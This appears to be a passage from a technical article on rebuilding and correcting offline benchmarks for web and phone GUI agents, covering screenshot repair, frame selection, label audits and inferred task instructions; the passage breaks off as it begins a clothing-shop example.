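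Some reused Mind2Web images contain a much stronger hint. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* also shortened the tall captures around the target, then drew a red box on it. The box made sense there because the model had to infer the person's goal from their actions, and the text descriptions often didn't show which button the person had clicked. In a next-action test, the box would reveal the answer. NeuLab's *Mind2Web_bbox_eval*, another evaluation set, includes a file with "gt_crop" in its name, which suggests images cropped around the ground truth. Checking some images before using a ready-made version can reveal such hints.

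### Two cleaned versions of the same test

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, produced the version that most screenshot agents now use, Multimodal-Mind2Web. They matched each HTML document with its screenshot from the raw dump. People then checked that the target was visible and that the page had rendered correctly. They did this only for the three test splits, and Hugging Face warns that the training split may still contain badly rendered images. (The files also keep each step's original operation, so a builder can separate hovers and Enter presses from real clicks without going back to the traces.)

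Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, separately cleaned the same test data and removed samples with incorrect boxes.

| Test split | Tasks in the original | Lu, Yang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 252 | 242 | 177 |
| Cross-website | 177 | 167 | 142 |
| Cross-domain | 912 | 867 | 694 |
| Total | 1,341 | 1,276 | 1,013 |

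One group kept 95% of the tasks and the other kept 76%. The stricter visibility check presumably explains much of the difference, though the published totals don't break down the removed tasks by fault.

Scores differ by a point or two between versions. Flan-T5-XL got 52.0%, 38.9% and 39.6% of steps right on the three original splits, in the order of the table. On Multimodal-Mind2Web, Zheng and colleagues report 53.5%, 41.1% and 38.9% for the same kind of model, although a new training run could also account for some of the change. Lu, Yang and colleagues compared their system's 39.4% on cross-task with 40.2% from Zheng and colleagues' paper, and described their system as slightly behind. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, so a gap of 0.8 points doesn't show which system is better.

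### Rendering stored pages again

If the stored screenshot is unusable, the page's saved code may be enough to make a new one. The builder opens the code in a browser with a fixed window size, turns off animations, waits for fonts and images to load, and takes a screenshot. The target's bounding box has to come from the same rendering. *ScreenParse* uses a window 1,440 pixels wide, and many pages laid out for 1,920 pixels would rearrange their columns to fit it. The old box would then miss the target, even after scaling.

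Rendering screenshots takes little compute. *Enhancing Vision-Language Pre-training with Rich Supervisions* (2024) reports rendering five million a day on 500 processors, using saved copies of each page's pictures, fonts and scripts. At that rate, one processor could redo all 14,193 steps of Multimodal-Mind2Web in a day and a half, but checking the results would take much longer.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired Mind2Web's training data this way in *GUICrafter*. They compared each rendered page with the original screenshot. If the two didn't match, they recaptured the page, or dropped the step if the page was incomplete or covered by a pop-up. They redrew inaccurate target boxes and removed steps with unclear task descriptions, along with every step whose history contained an invalid step. This left 4,966 steps, a loss of 36% if they started from the 7,775 in Multimodal-Mind2Web's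 training split.

The history rule may account for most of that loss. Suppose a share $p$ of steps is faulty, independently of one another. Step $t$ then survives only if it and all the steps before it are sound, so the share of steps that survive in an $n$-step task is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(1-p)^t.$$

With $p$ = 10% and eight steps, about the average length, this gives 64%. One faulty page in ten would therefore be enough to cause the whole loss. The surviving steps also come disproportionately from the beginnings of tasks, because 90% of first steps survive but only 43% of eighth steps. This does little harm when selecting training data, as Fan, Chen and colleagues were doing, but a test built this way would mostly measure how well agents start tasks. If agents get their history only as text, a bad screenshot at step 3 doesn't affect step 4, so the builder can keep step 4.

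*GUICrafter* also gives an error rate for boxes that software reads automatically from web pages and phone screens. Of 1,000 samples that Fan, Chen and colleagues inspected, 84.9% had no missing, overlapping or disordered elements. A sample failed if anything on the screen was wrong, so the error rate for a single target box should be lower than 15%. Such errors matter more in a test than in training. When Fan, Chen and colleagues raised the share of faulty samples in the first stage of training from 0% to 30%, the finished model's accuracy at finding Mind2Web elements fell only from 59.1% to 58.3%.

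Capturing the page from the live website is riskier. A new visit to the flight site shows an empty form, so the builder would have to repeat the person's earlier actions to get back to the step with New York filled in. The flights and prices would also be different by then.

Two recent projects rebuild the application itself. *WebAnything* (2026) makes working copies of websites from screenshots, page structure and the observed effects of actions. It treats the open and closed states of a menu as separate evidence, even though both have the same URL. When the evidence doesn't show what an action should do, the system collects more. *Trace2World* (2026) rebuilds phone apps from recordings of people using them. In one task, the user finds a snack company's profile in the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, messages its shop and rates the service. The rebuilt screens match the originals in everything the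 task depends on, but other details can differ. Such copies make online evaluation possible, but a benchmark builder can't reuse the recorded click coordinates as they are, because the buttons may have moved.

### Choosing frames from video

With video, the builder has thousands of frames to choose from and needs a rule for picking one per step. A frame from just before a click seems the obvious choice, but by then the pointer is usually resting on the answer. Suppose the task is to open the cheapest flight:

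| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10.0 s | The person clicks "Search" |
| 11.4 s | A list of flights appears, without prices |
| 12.6 s | The prices load |
| 13.2 s | The pointer starts to move |
| 13.7 s | The pointer reaches the cheapest flight, and its row changes colour |
| 14.0 s | The person clicks |

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a recorder that saves a frame 75 milliseconds before each burst of mouse or keyboard events. Its frame for the click would show a highlighted row with the pointer on it, and an agent could answer without reading a single price. (The recorder treats pointer movement as a separate burst, so it would also have a clean frame from just before 13.2 seconds.)

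*CUA-Suite* (2026) takes its test frames from halfway between two consecutive actions. With $\tau_t$ as the time of action $t$, that is

$$\frac{\tau_{t-1} + \tau_t}{2},$$

or 12.0 seconds here. The pointer hasn't moved yet, but the prices haven't loaded either, so the agent can only guess. The rule doesn't always hide the answer, since some people move the pointer at once and then read for a few seconds before clicking. *CUA-Suite* adds a precaution for recordings that list pointer movements as separate actions. It leaves those movements out of the test and the history, and gives the click the earlier frame that belonged to the movement.

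For AgentNet, the *OpenCUA* pipeline uses pointer movement rather than time to choose the screenshot for each mouse click. It starts at the moment the pointer began to move and searches backwards for the last visually distinct frame. In the example, this frame should show the list with prices and the pointer still where "Search" had been. The pipeline also adds a frame from after the final action, so the stop step shows the finished screen.

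This rule fails when somebody moves early. If the person slides the pointer down at 11.0 seconds, while the page is still loading, the frame before the movement still shows the search form. *UI-Mate* handles such cases by repairing individual frames. Fixed checks and a vision-language model first review the recording. If the pointer or a hover effect reveals the target, the pipeline takes an earlier frame, and if the page is still loading, it takes a later one. When the saved frames aren't enough, it can go back to the original recording within a time limit. It then checks the new frame, and removes a trajectory only if the damage can't be repaired or the annotation tool appears in the images. *UI-Mate* uses the repaired recordings for training, after a model adds written reasoning, but the same repairs would work for a test.

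Sometimes a recording has no usable frame for a step. For example, the pointer may already be resting where the cheapest flight will appear, so it marks the answer in every frame where the page is complete. The pipeline in *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which makes trajectories from video tutorials, accepts a frame only if the layout matches the moment of the action, the target is fully visible and the pointer is outside the target's box. When no frame meets all three conditions, the pipeline keeps the default frame from before the screen changed and flags the step for quality control. The report also describes a fault in which the frame is taken slightly too late, after the clicked menu item has disappeared.

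In a test, a flagged step should stay in the history but not count towards the score. Even a modest share of leaks can matter. If an agent would get half the steps right without help, and the pointer gives away the answer on 20% of steps, an agent that always follows the pointer scores

$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 60\%.$$

An agent that ignores the pointer stays at 50%, so the leak can also change which of two agents comes out ahead.

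### Cleaned page code

Agents that read page code also usually get a rebuilt observation, because builders shorten the code first. Deng and colleagues cut the average Mind2Web page from 1,135 elements to 580, using rules that kept the target element in 94.7% of cases in the training data. In the other 5.3%, an agent that sees only the cleaned page cannot choose the right element. Multimodal-Mind2Web still contains such steps, with empty lists of accepted elements even though the target remains in the raw HTML.

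If the test pages lose targets at the same rate, no agent limited to them can get more than 94.7% of steps right. The limit on whole tasks is much lower. With 7.3 actions per task and losses independent of one another, a perfect agent would complete

$$0.947^{7.3} \approx 67\%$$

of tasks.

Keeping only the 50 top-ranked elements loses more targets. The ranker found 88.9% of targets on the cross-task split and 85.3% on the cross-website split. If those figures count only targets that survived cleaning, then after both losses 84% and 81% of all targets reach the larger model. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' statement that around 20% of targets are missing from the candidates. Agents that work from screenshots don't have this limit, so comparing them with agents that read the code partly measures how good the cleaning was.

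Leaving out steps with missing targets would raise the scores of agents that read the cleaned pages, but restoring only those targets would hint at the answers. If the cleaning rules delete unlabelled icons and the builder restores only the ones that are answers, an agent trained on these pages could learn to choose any unlabelled icon it sees. Loosening the rule for all similar elements on every page is safer, though it makes the pages longer.

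*VeriCUA* instead shows its model up to 150 lines of a long accessibility tree at a time, includes a count of the lines it left out, and lets the model search for the rest. The model can therefore still find omitted elements, though the system deletes those that have neither a name nor any properties. A test could offer agents the same kind of search, as long as every agent has it.

### Checking a rebuilt observation

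| Check | How to run it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The target is inside the image | Compare the corners of its box with the image's width and height | Elements hidden in a closed menu |
| The box covers the right element | Read the text inside the box and compare it with the element's label | Icons without text |
| The next frame fits the action | Look for the typed text or the chosen option in it | Actions with no visible effect |
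| Nothing shows the answer | Measure the distance from the pointer to the box, and search for highlights | Unusual hints |

A target element can have coordinates inside the image and still be invisible to the agent. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) drew boxes on Mind2Web pages using the dataset's own coordinates. Some boxes marked hidden elements, such as the options of a closed dropdown menu, and others overlapped neighbouring boxes. *Seeing the Options* (2026) cropped each candidate element from the full-page screenshots and removed duplicate candidates in about 8% of steps.

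If the page is open in a browser, the builder can test an element's box automatically. The pipeline in *Enhancing Vision-Language Pre-training with Rich Supervisions* clicks the centre of each element's box and checks which element responds. If the responding element isn't part of the expected one, the pipeline drops the expected element because something else is probably covering it.

*Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) goes further by comparing the effects of clicks at many points. The method blocks the resulting page loads and any requests that could change data on the server, so every click starts from the same state. It treats the most common effect inside the target's box as the target's effect. If a point inside the box has a different effect, the box also covers something else. The method needs a page whose scripts still run, so it is most useful during recording or on a rebuilt site.

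Hints are harder to find with rules, but a builder can test for them by giving a model the screenshots without the instructions and asking where the person clicked next. Some correct guesses are normal, since a large "Continue" button is easy to guess. If the model does much better on screenshots from one source or repair method than on similar ones from elsewhere, those screenshots probably contain hints.

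Each rebuilt frame also needs a flag in the provenance field showing whether the builder cropped it, rendered it again, or took it from another moment in the video, so that anyone can compare an agent's scores on original and rebuilt frames. Faulty frames also matter more as agents improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining failures. If 5% of a test's steps had an unusable image, those steps would account for about one in 15 failures for SeeClick, which failed 74.5% of cross-task steps in 2024. For *GUICrafter*'s larger model, which gets 68.4% right, they would account for about one in six.

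### What can't be recovered

Flight prices, search results and free seats came from a server at a particular moment, so nobody can find out what the person saw unless the recording tool saved the network traffic or an image. A full-page capture doesn't show which part of the page was on the screen, so the builder can't reproduce the person's view without the scroll position in the trace. A menu that opens only under the pointer may be closed in every stored copy of the page. Pages the person never opened are missing, and some stored pages have lost the addresses their links led to.

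A language model can generate a plausible screen to fill any of these gaps, as GPT-4o-mini did for the AutoWebGLM recordings in GAE-Bench. A generated screen can be good enough for finding similar recordings, but not for testing clicks, because the person acted on the original screen and their action is not evidence that the button is on the generated one. When the original screen is gone, the benchmark builder should keep the action in the history as text and leave the step unscored.

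## Finding and correcting wrong answers in the recordings

A trajectory can be complete, with a good screenshot at every step, and still contain wrong answers. The person may have tapped the wrong button, or the conversion software may have assigned a correct tap to a neighboring button. An agent that acts correctly on such a step is marked wrong. Discarding the whole recording would waste its correct steps, so builders try to find wrong answers and correct them one at a time.

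### How wrong answers limit the score

If a share $e$ of the recorded answers is wrong, an agent that always does the right thing gets about $1-e$ of the steps right. If the errors are independent of one another, it completes a share

$$(1-e)^n$$

of the tasks with $n$ steps. With 5% of answers wrong, that is $0.95^7 \approx 70\%$ of seven-step tasks. Errors that cluster in a few recordings do less damage. If all of them sit in a fifth of the recordings, where a quarter of the answers are then wrong, the limit rises to 83%.

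Li and colleagues point out that an agent needs to get 99% of steps right to complete 95% of five-step tasks. By the same calculation, a test can only show that an agent has reached 95% on such tasks if no more than about 1% of the recorded answers are wrong.

Wrong answers can also change which agent comes out ahead. Let $a$ be an agent's accuracy on the correctly recorded steps and $m$ the share of wrong answers that it happens to reproduce. Its score is

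$$(1-e)\,a + e\,m.$$

Suppose 10% of the recorded answers are wrong. An agent that matches 90% of the correct answers ($a$ = 90%) and none of the wrong ones scores 81%. An agent that matches 86% of the correct answers ($a$ = 86%) and half of the wrong ones scores 82.4%. The second agent could easily be one trained on recordings by the same annotators.

The error rate in the recordings is hard to infer from agents' scores. Yang and colleagues estimated that roughly 20% of AndroidControl's action types and coordinates are wrong, so an agent that always acted correctly would match only about 80% of steps. Yet Li and colleagues' best fine-tuned model scored 83.2% on the in-domain test split when it was given the annotators' step instructions. Either the estimate is too high for that version of the data or the model reproduced some of the wrong answers. The second seems likely, because an agent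 that follows a mistaken step instruction will match the mistaken action in the recording.

### Asking people to judge the recorded answers

The most direct way to estimate $e$ is a label audit, in which people (or models) look at the screens and decide whether each recorded action was right. In 2024, Chai and colleagues audited about 5% of the Android in the Wild test data after noticing faults such as long runs of repeated, useless screens and a search for a Lenovo ThinkPad on Target's website that was wrongly marked as complete.

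They drew one sample from episodes on which their own agent had scored poorly, with about 66% of its actions matching the recording, and another from the remaining episodes. Annotators first removed repeated screenshots, then judged the recorded action and the agent's action separately, so both could be marked correct.

| Sample | Recorded actions judged right | Agent's actions judged right |
|---|---|---|
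| Episodes with low agent scores | 81.25% | 86.43% |
| Remaining episodes | 93.43% | 93.95% |

On the low-scoring episodes, the annotators accepted 86% of the agent's actions, about 20 points more than the benchmark did. Some of that difference comes from errors in the recordings. In app-installation tasks, for example, a quarter of the recorded actions were wrong. In other cases, the person and the agent acted differently but were both right, as when they were asked for the capital of Spain and tapped different elements, both of which the annotators accepted.

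Neither row gives the error rate of the whole test set. The first sample overstates it because Chai and colleagues drew that sample from episodes where their agent disagreed with the recordings, and the second understates it because they had excluded those episodes. They don't report how large each group was, but their other figures narrow the range. The agent scored 78.7% overall, so the low-scoring group can't contain more than about 63% of the steps, or the agent would have needed over 100% on the rest. If both samples are representative of their groups, the overall error rate is between 6.6% and about 14%. If errors are also independent, a perfect agent would be marked correct on only 37% to 64% of tasks of average length (6.5 steps).

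These figures exclude the repeated screens, which are still in the released test data, so agents still have to answer them. Chai and colleagues also don't report how often two annotators agreed, or whether the annotators knew which action came from the agent. These omissions matter because the five-point gap in the first row is the evidence that the agent was right more often than the people who made the recordings.

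### Clicks assigned to the wrong element

Some wrong answers come from converting the recording into a benchmark, not from the person or agent who made it. Many recordings store a click as a pair of coordinates, so a builder who wants agents to choose from a list of elements has to work out which element the coordinates hit. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) audited a dataset in which this conversion had gone wrong on a large scale in *Guides That Cause Actions*.

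The WebMRE dataset has 541 tasks and 5,293 steps. Its recordings come from successful runs on WebArena's self-hosted sites by OpAgent, an AI agent, rather than from humans. *OpAgent* (2026) describes a system in which Gemini 3 Pro plans and checks the work while a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL model finds the places to click. The system completed 581 of WebArena's 812 tasks (71.6%), which matches the number of recordings in the source collection. A checking program had verified each run, so the clicks presumably worked when OpAgent made them. A builder would face the same conversion problem with human recordings that store only coordinates.

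*MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) converted recorded clicks into numbered answers by replaying each step, drawing a numbered box around every interactive element on the page, and taking the box that contained the click as the answer. This fails when a menu opens on top of the page, because the click then falls inside both the menu item's box and the box of an element underneath. In 21.4% of the steps that needed a target, the click fell outside every numbered box, and *MAG* keeps those steps only as coordinates.

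Each step also has a "guide", a sentence telling a human user what to do, such as "Click the Reports menu item in the left sidebar". GPT-5.5 drafted the guides and people checked them. The guides can help find bad conversions, since the text of the right element should resemble the guide. *MAG* reports that 3.9% of its click targets look suspect by a test of this kind.

Gan, Liang and colleagues found that such a test misses short labels. On the first step of the dataset, the guide tells the user to click "Reports", but the recorded target is "Pending Reviews". The right element shares one word with a 14-word guide, so its token F1 is only

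$$\frac{2 \times 1}{1 + 14} \approx 0.13.$$

A second rule flags a click if the recorded target shares no meaningful word with the guide, but the guide contains the full text of some other element. The first rule had flagged 100 steps. Together, the two rules flagged 1,108 of roughly 2,500 clicks.

Three AI models from different companies then acted as judges. Each received the screenshot, the guide, the recorded target, the click's coordinates and the list of elements. It could confirm the target, choose a different one, or reject every element on the list. A verdict needed two votes out of three, and a new target needed two votes for the same element. The judges had instructions to confirm the recorded target when unsure. They reviewed 365 flagged test steps and the 100 steps from the first rule, 465 in total.

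| Verdict | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A different element is right | 225 | 48% |
| No listed element is right | 128 | 28% |
| Recorded element confirmed | 54 | 12% |
| No majority | 58 | 12% |

The audit therefore changed 353 of the 465 labels, or 76%. Even if every other click in the dataset were correct, the error rate for clicks would be about 14%, compared with the 3.9% that the earlier test flagged.

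Nobody audited the other 643 flagged steps, which are all in the training data. If 76% of those labels are wrong too, models trained on WebMRE learn from nearly 500 bad targets. Such errors may explain one published example, in which a fine-tuned model writes that the user should open the Reports menu but then clicks "Pending Reviews". The conversion had confused the same two elements.

Nobody checked the unflagged labels either, and both rules depend on the guide. If GPT-5.5 described the wrongly assigned element when it drafted a guide, the guide and the label agree, and neither rule flags the error. The rules are also of little use for an icon that has no text.

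*MAG* took its screenshots by revisiting each step's address, so a menu that was open during the original run may be closed in the picture. Gan, Liang and colleagues mark 59% of steps as possibly affected. Some of the 128 steps without a right element may therefore have a correct click and a faulty screenshot.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is both one of the three judges and one of the models that the benchmark grades. Gan, Liang and colleagues argue that this gave it no advantage, because it finished last, with 20.4% of steps right. But it produced output in a valid format on only 70.5% of steps, and the rest counted as wrong. Among its valid outputs, 29% were right, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.8. This doesn't show that the labels are biased towards Gemini, since the steps on which it produced valid output may have been easier, but its last place doesn't rule out bias.

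### Correcting the steps that every model fails

*AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) gives the fullest account of correcting a phone benchmark made from human recordings. Leung, Xi and Zuo worked on the AndroidControl test data, mainly its "hard" version, in which the agent gets the overall goal without the step instructions. They argue that the benchmark's flaws made agents look much worse than they are.

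Their first change was to the scoring. With $p$ the agent's point, $p^*$ the recorded one and $\tau$ a tolerance, they describe the usual rule as

$$\mathbf{1}\left[\lVert p - p^* \rVert \le \tau\right],$$

with $\tau$ often set to zero. They replaced it with

$$\mathbf{1}\left[p \in B(p^*)\right],$$

where $B(p^*)$ is the box of the smallest element that contains the recorded point. A tap anywhere on the right button then counts.

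To find faulty answers, they next ran three models (Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1) and flagged every item that all three failed, reasoning that a faulty item was more likely than three incapable models. A language model then reviewed each flagged item along with the failed attempts. It identified the cause of the failure and could propose a new instruction or answer. Human experts checked a random sample of these proposals, but the paper doesn't report the sample's size or the share of proposals they rejected. The algorithm in the paper applies only verified corrections, so it is unclear what happened to proposals outside the sample.

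An example shows each kind of fault. In the art app Artsy, the recorded answer is to swipe left, although relevant search results are already on the screen, so the correction accepts tapping a result. In a cooking app, the recorded answer is to type "venison goulash", and the correction also accepts tapping the search bar first. (Li and colleagues had merged such a tap with the typing that follows it, so in their own experiments this conflict didn't arise.)

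The third example is a DeviantArt task in which the original instruction is to get inspiration from literature artwork by a particular artist. The corrected instruction is to explore the "Daily Deviations" section. This makes the task clearer, but the agent no longer has to work out where to go. An agent that passes the new version might therefore fail a fair version of the old one.

These are the results on the hard subset:

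| Model | Original score | With box matching | After corrections | Action type right, original | Action type right, box matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 59.3% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% | 77.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% | 67.3% | 82.9% |
| Magma-R1 (their own) | 57.6% | 69.1% | 75.3% | 78.2% | 80.0% |

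Leung and colleagues define the score as the share of tasks with every step right, and *Learning with Challenges* (2026), which adopts the benchmark, repeats that definition. But the reported scores only make sense as the share of individual steps that are right. If Qwen3-VL-235B chose the right type of action on 67.3% of steps and its errors were independent, it would get every action type right in only 11% of tasks of average length, so its score of 61% could hardly be the share of tasks it completed.

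### What the higher scores measure

Box matching can't explain all of Qwen3-VL-235B's rise from 61.2% to 71.7%. A step counts only if the action type is right, and a more generous rule for locations doesn't make a scroll count as a tap. The model's original outputs could have scored 67.3% at most, so at least 4.4 of the 10.5 points came from something else. Its action-type accuracy rose by 15.6 points in this stage, and its location accuracy by only 1.6. Perhaps Leung and colleagues ran the model again with a different prompt, or changed how the scoring program read its answers.

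The other four models' results look more like the expected effect of box matching. Their action-type accuracy rose by about two points or less, while their location accuracy rose by 12 to 19 points.

The original metric also differs from the one that Leung and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues already accepted any point inside the target's box when they introduced AndroidControl. They also treated a tap on the screen's "Back" button as equivalent to the system's back action, and a tap on an app's name as equivalent to opening the app. Box matching therefore restores a rule from 2024 that some later papers had replaced with a distance. (Most AndroidControl steps are taps, so a model could hardly score 61% with a tolerance of zero. The baseline must have allowed some distance.)

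Both papers choose the smallest element, which causes a problem when a button contains a separate text label. The label's box is smaller than the button's, so an agent that taps the button's edge would miss the target. Mind2Web's rule of accepting the nearest clickable element avoids this.

The second stage has a problem of a different kind, because it only looks for errors that cost the models points. If a recorded answer is wrong and any of the three models happens to match it, nobody reviews it. With $m_k$ as the probability that model $k$ reproduces a given wrong answer, and the models independent, the chance of a review is

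$$(1-m_1)(1-m_2)(1-m_3).$$

If each model reproduces a quarter of the wrong answers, only 42% of those answers come up for review. The other 58% stay in the test, and agents that give them are still scored as correct.

The resulting score can even be too high. Suppose a test has 1,000 steps, 100 of them with wrong recorded answers, and a model gets 700 of the other 900 right. On the 100 faulty steps, it acts correctly 60 times, reproduces the wrong answer 25 times and makes some other mistake 15 times. For simplicity, suppose the other two models match none of the other 75 wrong answers.

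| Version of the test | Steps counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 700 + 25 | 72.5% |
| Only the 75 failed items corrected | 700 + 60 + 25 | 78.5% |
| All 100 wrong answers corrected | 700 + 60 | 76.0% |

The model's score is 3.5 points too low on the original test and 2.5 points too high after the one-sided correction. The models used for flagging start with no points on any item under review, so correcting those items can only raise their scores. Leung and colleagues grade these same models on the corrected benchmark. A higher score after this kind of correction is therefore weak evidence that the models are better than people thought.

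Leung and colleagues say that about 30% of AndroidControl has flaws. They also report unclear tasks in 24.13% of "samples", several valid actions in 8.12% and wrong answers in 37.63%, a total of 69.9%. These percentages can't plausibly be shares of the whole benchmark. If 37.63% of all answers were wrong, a model that didn't reproduce them could score at most 62.4%, but Qwen3-VL-235B scored 71.7% before anyone had corrected an answer.

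They may instead be shares of the flagged items, though the paper doesn't confirm this. If the models flagged about 30% of the benchmark and 70% of those items were faulty, 21% of the benchmark would be faulty, including about 11% with wrong answers. The 21% is close to Yang and colleagues' rough figure for errors in action types and coordinates, although the two categories aren't the same.

On that reading, the corrections affected about 21% of the items but raised Qwen3-VL-235B's score by only 4.8 points, so the net change from failure to success was less than a quarter of the corrected items. The model apparently got most of them wrong under the new answers too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the faults mainly caused correct behaviour to be marked wrong.

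### Designing a two-sided audit

Flagging is still worthwhile because it directs people to the steps that probably need work. In WebMRE, three out of four flagged labels needed a change. Builders can also choose better flags than "every model failed". The recording is more likely to be wrong if three models all choose the same element instead of the recorded one than if they fail in three different ways, which may only mean that the step is hard. Rules that don't depend on whether the models succeed, such as comparing typed text with the instruction, can also find wrong answers that models reproduce.

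Alongside the flagged steps, the builder should audit a random sample of the unflagged ones. If a share $f$ of the steps carries a flag, and the audit finds error rates of $p_F$ among flagged steps and $p_U$ among the others, the estimate for the whole test is

$$e = f\,p_F + (1-f)\,p_U.$$

Take a test with 8,000 steps, 30% of them flagged and 70% of those wrong. If people check 300 unflagged steps and find 12 errors, $p_U$ is 4%, and the overall error rate is 23.8% rather than 21%. About 220 wrong answers would remain after the builder had corrected every flagged step. That may be enough to justify a full review. (To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the builder needs about 300 randomly chosen steps without a single error.)

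Two reviewers should judge each sampled step independently, without seeing what any graded model did. Ideally, they choose their own action before seeing the recorded one, since it is easy to accept a plausible recorded answer without checking it carefully. They can then look at the screen after the action to check whether the recorded tap did what the person seems to have intended. A third reviewer can settle disagreements, and any step that remains disputed should stay in the history but not count towards the score.

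Raw agreement between reviewers can look better than it is, because most recorded answers are right and two careless reviewers would approve most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ the observed agreement and $p_c$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}.$$

If two reviewers each reject 10% of answers, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The builder should report both the observed agreement and kappa, along with how often the reviewers caught errors planted in the sample.

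Reviewing every step may take less time than it seems. The processed high-level test data that Li and colleagues used has 7,897 steps. At one minute per step, two people could each check all of it in about 130 hours. A total of 260 hours seems reasonable for a test that many laboratories will use for years, and a full review removes the need to guess which errors went unflagged.

The builder should save the agents' outputs once and score them under every version of the answers and rules to measure how each correction changes the scores. If Leung and colleagues had done this for the box-matching stage, action-type accuracy would not have changed. When instructions change, the agents have to answer again. Those changes need a separate version so that readers can tell how much of a gain comes from rewritten tasks.

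Versions also need distinct names. AndroidControl now has at least three cleaned test sets: AndroidControl-Curated; Yang and colleagues' AndroidControl-v2, which has 398 samples; and *AndroidControl* Star, a subset on Hugging Face made for evaluating another agent. A score reported as "72% on AndroidControl" could come from any of these or the original.

Each released version should keep the old answer beside the new one, with the reason for the change and the reviewers' votes. If someone later shows that a correction was wrong, the builder can restore the original answer in the next numbered version and rescore the saved outputs.

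## Writing instructions, descriptions and test questions for old recordings

Recordings with usable screenshots and correct answers can still lack text that a test needs. A tool that logs people's everyday work doesn't record what they were trying to do, and few datasets include explanations of individual actions. Benchmark builders therefore add text later: an instruction inferred from the actions, a description of each step or screen, reasoning that leads to the action, a label for whether the task succeeded, and new questions based on parts of the recording. Language models write much of this text. Mistakes in the instruction matter most, because the instruction determines which actions are correct at every step.

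### Inferring the task from the actions

Yang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Robust*, built a benchmark of 5,318 tasks on websites and Windows programs by recording people first and writing the tasks afterwards, the reverse of the usual order. Volunteers did their routine activities while a tool saved a screenshot and the element's coordinates at every action. An object detector then classified each element as an icon, text or an input box. The pipeline labelled actions on icons and text as clicks and actions on input boxes as typing, and used text recognition to read the elements' labels. People had to add other actions by hand because the detector was bad at recognising them. Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, described each step and condensed the descriptions into a task, following a prompt to state the overall goal and emphasise the outcome of the last step. Finally, people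 corrected the text.

For Chinese tasks, annotators judged 78.6% of the step descriptions and 72.6% of the task descriptions correct. For English tasks, the figures were 71.7% and 86.7%. The paper's headline accuracy of "over 71%" is the lowest of these four figures. If 21.4% of step descriptions are wrong, as in the Chinese tasks, and the errors are independent, 62% of four-step recordings need at least one step description corrected.

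The other main result is that annotation became more than 19 times faster. Ten annotators took 150 minutes to produce 100 tasks by hand and 7.8 minutes to review 100 generated ones, so each task went from taking 15 minutes of one person's time to 47 seconds. The 47 seconds don't include recording, which Yang, Song and colleagues treat as almost no extra work. If recording took two minutes per task, the process would be about five times faster than producing tasks by hand.

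It is also not much time to compare several screenshots with a description. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction is to search for the best-selling comic book on Amazon, but the person in the recording searches for "comic book" and sorts by price, highest first. An agent that looks for a best-seller ranking would fail this task.

### How often people and models recover the goal

To measure how well anyone can infer a goal, *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* used recordings whose original instructions were available, hid the instructions, and asked people and models to write new ones. Its criterion for a match is strict. Let $R(A)$ be the set of reasonable trajectories that complete instruction $A$. Then $A$ satisfies $B$ if

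$$R(A) \subseteq R(B),$$

and the two match if each satisfies the other. "Buy the cheapest blue shirt" satisfies "buy a blue shirt", but not the reverse.

| Who wrote the new instruction | Matches the original, Mind2Web | Matches the original, AITZ (phones) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 59% |

These models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better. But the human scores suggest that better models will still hit a limit, because some recordings don't contain enough information to work out the original instruction. For example, if the instruction was to turn Wi-Fi on and it was already on, the recording only shows someone looking at the Wi-Fi settings.

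Having two people write instructions doesn't solve this, because they can agree with each other and still miss the original task. On AITZ, the two annotators' instructions matched each other in 94% of cases, 18 percentage points more often than they matched the original instruction. In a Mind2Web example, the task was to book a truck with a 12-inch feature. The person chose the only one available, which was also the cheapest, and both annotators wrote "book the cheapest truck".

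The models also made plainer errors. Between 12% and 22% of their instructions described a task that the recording didn't complete. If a builder used these instructions in an offline test, the recorded answers would lead agents away from the stated goal.

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) traces where such errors arise. In its system, one model summarises each step, using the neighbouring steps as context. The summarising model may guess at the user's purpose only in a separate field, which the system deletes. Another model then combines the summaries into an instruction. On Mind2Web, the summaries lost 16% of the facts in the original instructions, and the combining stage lost 18% of the remainder, so about 69% survived. The combining stage also invented 8% of the facts in the new instructions. Of the other facts in the new instructions, 20% came from the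 summaries but weren't in the original instructions.

Models learn to invent some details during training because the original instructions they must reproduce contain details missing from the summaries they are given. When Cohen and colleagues removed those details from the training targets, the share of correct facts rose from 75.6% to 81.4%, although the model also left out slightly more.

Cohen and colleagues also had experts write new instructions for 100 AndroidControl recordings. Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement score rose from 0.635 against the dataset's instructions to 0.724 against the experts'. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the dataset. However, the experts, like the model, worked from the recordings, so both lacked the same information. One original task was to delete all emails from a certain sender when there were none. "Look for emails from this sender" fits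 that recording better, but it no longer tests whether an agent can tell that there is nothing to delete.

### Four instructions for one recording

Suppose a tool records someone on a clothing shop's website:

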